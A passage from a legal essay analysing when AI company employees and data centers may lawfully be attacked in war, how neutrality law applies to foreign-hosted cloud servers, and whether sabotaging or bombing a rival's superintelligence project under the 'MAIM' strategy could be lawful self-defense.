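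The objection is strong for AI, where a few researchers may contribute much of a company's progress and an enemy can easily describe them as indispensable. But Schmitt's approach allows attacks on scientists only if they do their research in order to produce or employ a weapon, not if the research merely turns out to be useful for one. A researcher who improves a general language model would therefore normally stay protected on his view too, even if an army later adopts the model. Engineers who build military targeting software are at much greater risk under his test.

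Schmitt leaned toward thinking the attacks on the Iranian scientists were lawful, but he did not reach a firm conclusion. He said he lacked the facts, including what each scientist was doing and how advanced the program was.

### Palantir's engineers

In March 2026, Iran threatened 18 technology companies, which it accused of helping to design and track assassinations. In a Völkerrechtsblog article, Keskin Kalyon examines what such an accusation would mean for employees of Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system. She also considers Gotham, another Palantir product, which can direct drones and satellites to collect information. She limits her analysis to employees in countries already parties to the war.

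News reports citing unnamed sources said the US military used Palantir's AI to identify potential targets in Iran. Palantir responds that Maven does not make lethal decisions and that people choose and approve the targets. That matters to who is responsible for a strike, but it does not settle the status of an engineer who helps find the target. Under the Guidance, someone can directly participate by identifying a target even if an officer later decides whether to fire.

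Keskin Kalyon concludes that most Palantir employees are protected from attack, including human resources staff and engineers who work on its general AI infrastructure, but that employees who supply tactical information for particular operations lose protection. She would not infer an employee's purpose from the company's contracts or its chief executive's speeches. This is a fairly orthodox reading of the Guidance.

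More contentiously, she argues that an engineer who helps operate Maven or Gotham in the campaign against Iran may be directly participating in hostilities without knowing which strikes will follow. The campaign would be the "predetermined operation" that the engineer is helping to prepare. She relies on Melzer's example of a trainer who prepares fighters for a planned attack without knowing exactly when or where it will happen.

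The Guidance supports part of this argument. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack counts as direct participation even if the crew will fly the next day and choose the target in the air. An engineer, likewise, can participate directly without knowing the target. But the bombs are for a particular mission, and the trainer is preparing fighters for a particular attack. The Guidance expressly excludes preparations for "a general campaign of unspecified operations". Keskin Kalyon goes from the point that a participant needn't know an operation's details to the claim that no specific operation is needed.

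If the whole air campaign counted as one operation, mechanics at distant depots and drivers moving bombs between warehouses would also be helping to prepare it, though the Guidance classes such general supply work as indirect. Keskin Kalyon wants to keep the time limit on losing protection, but treating a campaign as one operation would undermine it, because an engineer's participation might then last for months.

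Her concern is still reasonable. Software like Maven can produce targets continuously, and its operators may never learn which of their results led to a strike. But the stricter reading can deal with many of these cases. Under that reading, an engineer who spends a shift searching for missile launchers that aircraft are waiting to attack is taking part in a specific operation, while one who repairs the software's login page that week is not, even during the same campaign.

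### Six jobs under the two views

The table applies both approaches to six jobs. The narrow view follows the Guidance. The broad view combines Schmitt's test with the American Manual's considerations. These two differ in detail but often lead to similar results. "Attackable" means only that the person has lost civilian protection. An attacker must still avoid excessive harm to other people.

| Job | Narrow view | Broad view |
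|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Protected unless helping to plan or direct an operation | Same |
| Researcher on a general model | Protected | Protected unless the research is for a weapon |
| Engineer tuning a model to identify targets | Protected unless preparing it for a particular operation | Possibly attackable if the work is critical to attacks |
| Engineer deployed with a unit during operations | Attackable while contributing to a particular operation | Attackable, possibly between operations too |
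| Data center technician | Protected | Protected in nearly all cases |
| Defender of a military network | Attackable while repelling an enemy attack | Attackable, possibly between attacks too |

A chief executive who sells software to an army provides commercial support, however valuable it is. The American Manual treats civilian leaders as lawful targets if they have operational command of the armed forces, and it counts planning or authorizing a combat operation as direct participation. Signing a contract doesn't give an executive operational command or amount to planning or authorizing an operation. An executive who helped officers choose targets, however, could be participating directly.

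The views differ most about the engineer who tunes a model to identify targets. On the narrow view, teaching the model to recognize tanks more accurately is weapons design, but retraining it overnight on images of an air defense site that aircraft will attack in the morning is preparation for a specific attack. On the broad view, the general improvement might also count as direct participation if forces were about to rely on it. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers advising companies on risk, warns that an aggressive adversary might argue that staff who refine AI models for target identification are directly participating, but it does not endorse that argument.

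Merely being deployed with a unit does not make an engineer a target. Running the software that guides an attack counts as direct participation in hostilities, but repairing office laptops at a headquarters does not, even while a battle is going on outside. The narrow view can also have harsher consequences for engineers who run such software. If a state gives a contractor a continuous role in conducting hostilities, the Guidance treats the contractor as part of the state's armed forces, even without a uniform or formal enlistment. The contractor could then be attacked between operations as well.

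A technician who replaces failed disks is more like a worker in a munitions factory, even if some of the disks hold military data. Defending a military network can put an employee at greater risk of losing protection from attack, because both the Guidance and the Manual count defending a military objective against enemy attack as direct participation. The Manual gives the example of crewing an anti-aircraft gun. Blocking an enemy's intrusion into an air defense network during a raid is a close digital equivalent, but installing routine updates or keeping criminals out of the network is not. Someone defending a hospital's computers from an unlawful attack would also remain protected, because the purpose would be to protect the hospital rather than to help one side defeat the other.

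### Working from home and regaining protection

Distance from the fighting does not protect an employee. An engineer who guides a drone strike from another city causes harm just as directly as one sitting beside the commander. But distance can shorten the period of participation. Under the Guidance, a civilian who fights may be attacked while traveling to a specific attack and returning from it. A remote engineer makes no such journey, so they lose protection only during the act itself and any preparation integral to it, and regain it after logging off.

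Critics call this a "revolving door" because the same person can lose and regain protection every day. Melzer defended it as a deliberate part of the law that prevents attacks on people who pose no military threat at the time. Past participation also does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. The Department of Defense rejects the revolving door. It holds that a civilian who follows a pattern of direct participation can be attacked between acts and regains protection only after stopping permanently. Otherwise, it argues, such civilians would be better protected than soldiers, whom the enemy may attack while they sleep.

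Suppose an engineer selects targets from home every night from ten until six and takes her children to school at eight. Under the Guidance, the enemy may attack her during her shift but not on the way to school. Under the American approach, the enemy may be allowed to attack her at either time if she plans to work again that night. On both views, her children count fully in the proportionality assessment, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare them. The attacker would also need good evidence of what she does during her shifts, which a staff directory or professional networking profile would rarely provide.

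### Executives who become reserve officers

In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology figures, including serving executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. This raises a question about their legal status, because members of the armed forces can lawfully be attacked whatever they are doing. That includes an officer on duty who only advises on software procurement.

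Under the Guidance, reservists stop being members of the regular armed forces, for targeting purposes, when they leave active duty and return to civilian life. An executive who serves for a few weeks and then goes back to the company would become a civilian again. The executive's status is less clear if he or she alternates between the two roles within the same week or does Army work from a company office. The American Manual bases soldiers' status partly on the fact that commanders can assign them a combat role at any time. That reasoning applies less well to a reservist whom the Army must first recall. The commission affects only the officer's own status, so the executive's colleagues remain civilians.

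### Employees inside a targeted building

Many employees face a greater danger from attacks on their workplace than from attacks aimed at them. Even if a data center is a lawful target, the attacker must count the expected deaths of its civilian technicians when assessing proportionality.

The first edition of the American Manual, published in 2015, stated instead that harm to civilians who knowingly worked in a military objective, such as a munitions factory, did not prevent an attack under the proportionality rule, because those workers had assumed the risk. After criticism from legal scholars, the Defense Department changed the text in 2016 to require attackers to consider such workers and take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to them.

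The revision did not end the dispute. The department's general counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, said that commanders could still weigh the workers' choice to support military operations. Schmitt and two other scholars, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, objected that customary law did not support discounting civilian lives this way. Another scholar, Janina Dill, argued that a civilian either counts fully or is a lawful target. Just Security reports that the department did not intend to create a sliding scale for weighing civilian lives, but that the revised text and its footnotes could give military lawyers that impression.

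The difference could decide whether a strike is lawful. Suppose an attack on a data center would kill 20 technicians, and that these deaths would be excessive in relation to a modest military advantage. A commander who counted each technician as half a civilian might approve the attack. The critics have the better argument, because the law recognizes no partial form of direct participation that could justify a discount. Technicians' choices are also often less free than the idea of assumed risk suggests, since many cloud employees do not know whether their building is used for military work.

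### Advice to technology companies

In 2023, a board of outside experts convened by the ICRC advised technology companies to monitor whether their services could involve employees in direct participation in hostilities, and recommended separating military from civilian infrastructure where feasible. In October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together states and Red Cross organizations, adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from digital operations in war. Conference resolutions do not bind states, and the definition of direct participation is still disputed.

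The ICRC is also developing a "digital emblem", a machine-readable sign that would do online what the red cross does on an ambulance. According to Hickey and colleagues, its backers announced the deployment of a prototype in July 2026. The emblem would identify the systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organizations, but it would not mark an ordinary cloud company's staff as civilians.

Hickey and colleagues recommend that companies teach employees which tasks might expose them to attack and how their public statements might look to an enemy. Companies could also announce that their staff do not take part in hostilities and publish limits on what they will do for military customers. Such statements may prevent mistakes, but they cannot protect an engineer who is selecting targets. Under the Guidance, a company could reduce the risk to its employees by letting soldiers operate targeting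 software and limiting its own staff to general training and maintenance. Its trainers would need to avoid helping a unit prepare for a particular strike, because that counts as direct participation.

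## What if the data center is in a neutral country, or there is no war?

An army's cloud servers may be in a neutral country. In April 2026 UNIDIR warned that a belligerent might feel compelled to strike them far outside the war zone, which could spread the conflict. Such a strike must comply with the targeting rules, the law of neutrality and the law on the use of force. If the two states are at peace, the main question is whether the attacker may use force at all.

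### What a neutral state must prevent

The written rules come from Hague Convention V, the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), which makes neutral territory "inviolable". Belligerents may not move troops or munitions convoys across it or build a radio station there to communicate with their forces. They also may not use a station they built there before the war if it is purely military and closed to the public. The neutral state must not allow any of this.

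The convention places far fewer limits on private business. A neutral need not stop companies from exporting arms to a belligerent. It also need not stop a belligerent from using telegraph cables or radio equipment on the neutral's territory, whether the state or a company owns them. If it restricts either activity, it must restrict both sides equally and ensure that private owners of cables and radio equipment also treat both sides equally. By its terms, the convention applies only if every belligerent has joined it, but states generally accept its central rules as customary law.

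A neutral country can treat both sides equally and still favor one. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) describes how the United States banned coded wireless messages in the First World War. Britain had cut Germany's only transatlantic telegraph cable but still had secure cables of its own, so the rule mostly hurt Germany. A neutral country that closed its cloud services to both armies today would hurt only the army that relied on them.

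### Telegraph line, arms sale or military base?

Cloud computing partly resembles each of the activities covered in 1907. A message that passes through a neutral country's servers is much like a telegram. Renting out computing power resembles an arms sale, because a private company supplies something useful to an army. But unlike exported weapons, which are used elsewhere, rented servers are used on neutral soil. If an army runs targeting software on them, they start to resemble the military radio station that a neutral country must not allow.

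Governments agree most about data that only passes through a neutral country. CCDCOE's *Neutrality* collects their positions, and France and Austria both accept that such routing does not breach the country's neutrality. The Czech Republic says a neutral state must not let belligerents use computing infrastructure on its territory for military purposes, but makes an exception for public, openly accessible networks such as the internet. It is unclear whether a commercial cloud fits that exception, because anyone can rent space on one, but a server that analyzes drone video does more than carry communications. Israel doubts that the inviolability of neutral territory applies in the same way in cyberspace.

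The 1907 distinction between public and military stations is a sensible starting point. A neutral country should not host a cloud reserved for a foreign army's operations, but it need not police every account in a public one. It also cannot stop activity it is unable to detect. Austria holds that constant monitoring would be excessive, but that a neutral must stop hostile activity once it knows or should know of it.

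The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes a similar approach. It forbids belligerents to direct cyber operations against neutral infrastructure or to launch them from neutral territory. It also forbids neutrals to knowingly allow such launches. Under Rule 153, if the neutral fails to end a violation, the injured side may take the steps needed to counter it. The Manual's commentary limits this to serious violations that pose an immediate threat, when no feasible alternative exists. The injured side must normally warn the neutral first and give it reasonable time to act. CCDCOE adds that any forceful response must also comply with the UN Charter.

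These rules carry less authority than a treaty. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* presents them as experts' restatement of the law as of June 2016. According to *Non-Participation in Armed Conflict*, the few states whose military manuals cover cyber warfare do not generally follow the Tallinn Manual. The rules also concern hacking more than bombing. Firing a missile at a data center in a neutral country would plainly violate that country's territory unless a similar exception applied.

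### Ukraine, the Netherlands and the Gulf

When Ukraine moved state data abroad in 2022, its most important government systems went to American cloud companies. Its biggest bank reportedly made a similar move, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026). Storing a state's tax or property records is not a military operation, so the countries hosting the servers had no duty to refuse them. Whether they had such a duty would be more debatable if Ukraine's army ran combat software there. Even then, a Russian missile strike on those servers would be a use of force against a country that had not attacked Russia.

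In the second case, Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI language model, as Klonowska and Schmitt noted in Just Security. The law of neutrality applies only to armed conflicts between states. Lawyers disagree about whether the Gaza war is one, partly because they disagree about whether Palestine is a state. Israel's wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 clearly qualify. If the unit had used Dutch servers to choose targets in Iran, and the Dutch government had known, Iran could have argued that the Netherlands had to stop it.

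Microsoft cut off the unit's access in autumn 2025. The 1907 rule on impartiality would have an odd result if it applied to such decisions. The Netherlands holds that a neutral may not deny one side access to its IT systems while allowing the other to use them. If the duty to supervise private telegraph owners also covers cloud companies, the Dutch government would have to make Microsoft treat the Israeli and Iranian armed forces alike, although US sanctions largely prevent American companies from serving Iran's. Few governments seem likely to accept that, which is a reason to doubt that the telegraph rule covers all cloud services.

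The UAE and Bahrain lost their neutral position in a different way. Iran aimed some of its first missiles and drones at US military facilities there. If it had attacked nothing else, the strikes would have raised the question of when a belligerent may attack enemy forces in neutral territory. But Iran also hit other sites, including the Amazon data centers, and Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that this undeniably began an armed conflict with both countries. The ordinary targeting rules then governed the strikes, though Iran's resort to force could still violate the UN Charter.

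### Can a state help the victim and stay neutral?

Traditional neutrality law prohibits a neutral government from arming one side, though its companies may sell weapons. Since 2022, many governments have armed Ukraine while maintaining that they are not parties to the war. The US Law of War Manual describes a doctrine of "qualified neutrality", under which a state may help the victim of aggression without becoming a belligerent. The doctrine rests on the argument that neutrals no longer have to treat an aggressor and its victim alike because the UN Charter outlaws aggression.

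Others reply that only a binding Security Council decision can release a neutral country from its duties. Austria recognizes such a release, but the Council could not have granted one against Russia, which has a veto. Switzerland took the stricter approach when it refused to let other countries pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. Some lawyers avoid the problem by justifying military aid as collective self-defense, which the UN Charter allows when the attacked country asks for help.

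If a government donated computing power to Ukraine's army, Russia would not be entitled to bomb the servers, even though a strict lawyer might call the donation a breach of neutrality. Supplying aid does not automatically make a country a party to the war, and Russia could not claim self-defense against help given to a state it had attacked.

### Threatening a rival's AI project in peacetime

A data center could also become a target before any war begins. In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy". They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to dominate every other state, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to building it.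 They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly tamper with its data, software or training runs to make the model perform badly. If that failed, the saboteur could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centers. The paper recommends building large AI data centers far from cities, which would limit deaths in an attack.

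The authors predict this standoff and also recommend it. They write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, but they also want states to clarify the steps of escalation and make the threat more stable. The Center for AI Safety urges policymakers to "put this strategy into action". Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* imagines how the United States might "reasonably respond" if China neared an insurmountable lead. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation and gives the prediction only about a 25% chance. He multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage US projects enough to delay them by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

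"Superintelligence Strategy" makes a strategic argument and does not examine whether the sabotage would be legal. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, come closer to a legal argument. They describe sabotage as self-defense and write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". But they cite no rule of international law, and under the Charter the right of self-defense depends on whether there has been an armed attack.

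### How the law treats each step

There appears to be no legal study of MAIM, so this analysis applies general law. The closest work is by two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who considered whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They summarized their findings in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024).

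Three rules matter before the question of self-defense arises. Sovereignty gives a state authority over its territory and the computers there. Non-intervention forbids other states from coercing it in matters that it may decide for itself. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force.

| Step | Sovereignty and non-intervention | Ban on force |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No general ban, though the method used may violate sovereignty | Not force |
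| Secret tampering with data or training | Disputed; unlawful intervention if coercive | Usually not force |
| Cyberattack that wrecks cooling or power equipment | Violation on the usual view | Probably force |
| Bombing a data center | Violation | Force |

The second step is the most disputed. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* notes a debate over whether sovereignty is itself a binding rule or only a principle behind other rules. If it is only a principle, secret tampering may violate no rule unless it amounts to intervention or force. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting data would rarely be force, and that careful operations could also avoid being coercive. But they were considering operations that impede a rival's progress. MAIM is meant to make the rival abandon a project or pursue it differently, which looks much more like coercion.

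Cyberattacks that cause physical damage are closer to bombing. Corn and Jensen give the example of Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, although no state has asserted this. An attack that burned out thousands of AI chips would be hard to distinguish from Stuxnet.

MAIM depends on threats that may themselves be unlawful. The International Court of Justice stated in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the circumstances would be unlawful. If a government announced that it would bomb a rival's data center once the rival's research reached a certain stage, the announcement itself could therefore violate Article 2(4), unless the government would have a right of self-defense at that stage.

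### Osirak and Iran

States have argued before over whether they may destroy a dangerous technology that no one has used yet. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad, and claimed self-defense against a future Iraqi bomb. The Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution that condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter and affirmed the right of Iraq and all other states to develop technology and nuclear power for peaceful purposes.

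Later practice is less clear. Few states objected when Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and some lawyers see this as a sign of growing tolerance for such attacks. But Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018 and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so other governments had no public legal claim to accept or reject.

When Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it argued that it had to act before Iran could build a weapon. The United States, which also bombed the sites, told the Security Council that it was defending Israel. Critics answered that no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. Some defenders of the bombing argued instead that Israel and Iran were already in a continuing armed conflict because they had exchanged strikes in 2024. That argument would not help a state that wanted to attack an AI project in peacetime.

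The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that in 2026 the US government stopped even pretending to comply with the law. The think tank criticizes the war, but its distinction between a contested legal defense and no defense is useful because states can change customary law only if they act in the belief that the law allows it. The Security Council's failure to condemn the recent strikes does not show that they were legal, because the United States can veto any such resolution.

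Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. Those efforts are a weak legal precedent, because many lawyers rejected the claim of self-defense even though the dispute concerned a recognized weapon and a state that had already fired missiles at Israel.

### Is building superintelligence an armed attack?

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many states and lawyers also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen. Under the traditional test, the need for defense must be so urgent that it leaves no time for deliberation. The test comes from the Caroline incident of 1837, in which British forces destroyed a ship in US territory.

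Training an AI model doesn't meet this description. It hurts nobody in the rival country, the model may have many civilian uses, and its owner may never decide to attack. The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that international law does not limit a state's armaments unless the state has accepted a limit. If a state may build bombers without committing an armed attack, it is hard to see why training an AI model would count as one. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack on the United States.

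The best contrary argument is that a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack is not seconds away. Some lawyers accept this view, as does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. A superintelligent system might let its owner disarm a rival almost at once by disabling its nuclear weapons, so the rival's last chance to defend itself could come while the model was still training. Hendrycks and Khoja propose acting when AI systems begin to design their successors without human involvement, because that could quickly produce an unbeatable lead.

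The last-window view still requires good evidence that the rival has decided to attack, and a closing window does not provide it. A powerful technology shows at most what the rival could do, and even that is uncertain here. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

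Timing also complicates the case for force. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put months or years between the start of self-directed AI research and superintelligence. They offer this as reassurance that rivals would have time to respond, but rivals could also use that time to negotiate, which makes it harder to show that force is necessary. If the process took only days, negotiation might be hopeless, but a rival would also have little time to confirm what was happening.

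An AI that escaped its makers' control could harm other countries even if its makers had no hostile intent. International law sometimes excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. This plea of necessity might excuse a limited cyber operation. It cannot excuse aggression, and in the usual view it does not allow one state to bomb another.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty whose parties would declare superintelligence a threat to them all and accept that self-defense may require preemptive action, including military attacks on AI hardware. They would also agree not to retaliate against measured action by one another. A state can consent to some foreign action on its own territory, so such a treaty might provide a legal basis for action among its members. But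 *Article XII*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also authorize action against states that never joined, and a treaty cannot take away those states' protection under the Charter. The drafters cite the Security Council's power to order military measures as a precedent, but that power belongs to the Council, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto its use.

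The law has few rules for the stage that worries all these authors, when the technology is being developed but war has not begun. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law leaves too many decisions about disruptive military technology to the people developing it. New limits on dangerous research would help fill that gap, but the gap does not create a right to bomb laboratories.

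### A peacetime strike and its consequences

If a state bombed a rival's data center, the strike would start an armed conflict, and the law of armed conflict would apply to the strike itself. Even with a valid claim of self-defense, the state could lawfully target the building only if it were a military objective. An attacker would have trouble showing this for a center that was training a general model with no firm plan for military use. A government project to develop new weapons would be much easier to classify as a military objective. Building the center in a remote area would reduce the expected civilian deaths but would not change the center's status.

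Other methods that Delaney lists would face greater legal obstacles. One is assassinating leading AI researchers, who would normally be protected as civilians even in wartime. Another is detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across much of the country, an attack that could not be limited to military objectives.

Critics of MAIM also fear that limited sabotage would lead to a larger war. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if companies secured their projects against hackers and saboteurs, governments would be left with only the threat of missiles, a dangerously unstable situation. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could misjudge which was ahead. Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, called MAIM's threats "unilateral and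 coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that the race would create these dangers with or without MAIM. They would reduce the risk through inspections, clearer warnings and limits on hardening data centers against attack. They also expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. That may happen, but a state that acts before most others accept the change still breaks existing law.

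Two other proposals from RAND depend less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* to make the AI industry better able to survive attacks, so that rivals would have less to gain from attacking it. A state needs no right of self-defense to strengthen its own data centers. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavily protected projects as an escalation.
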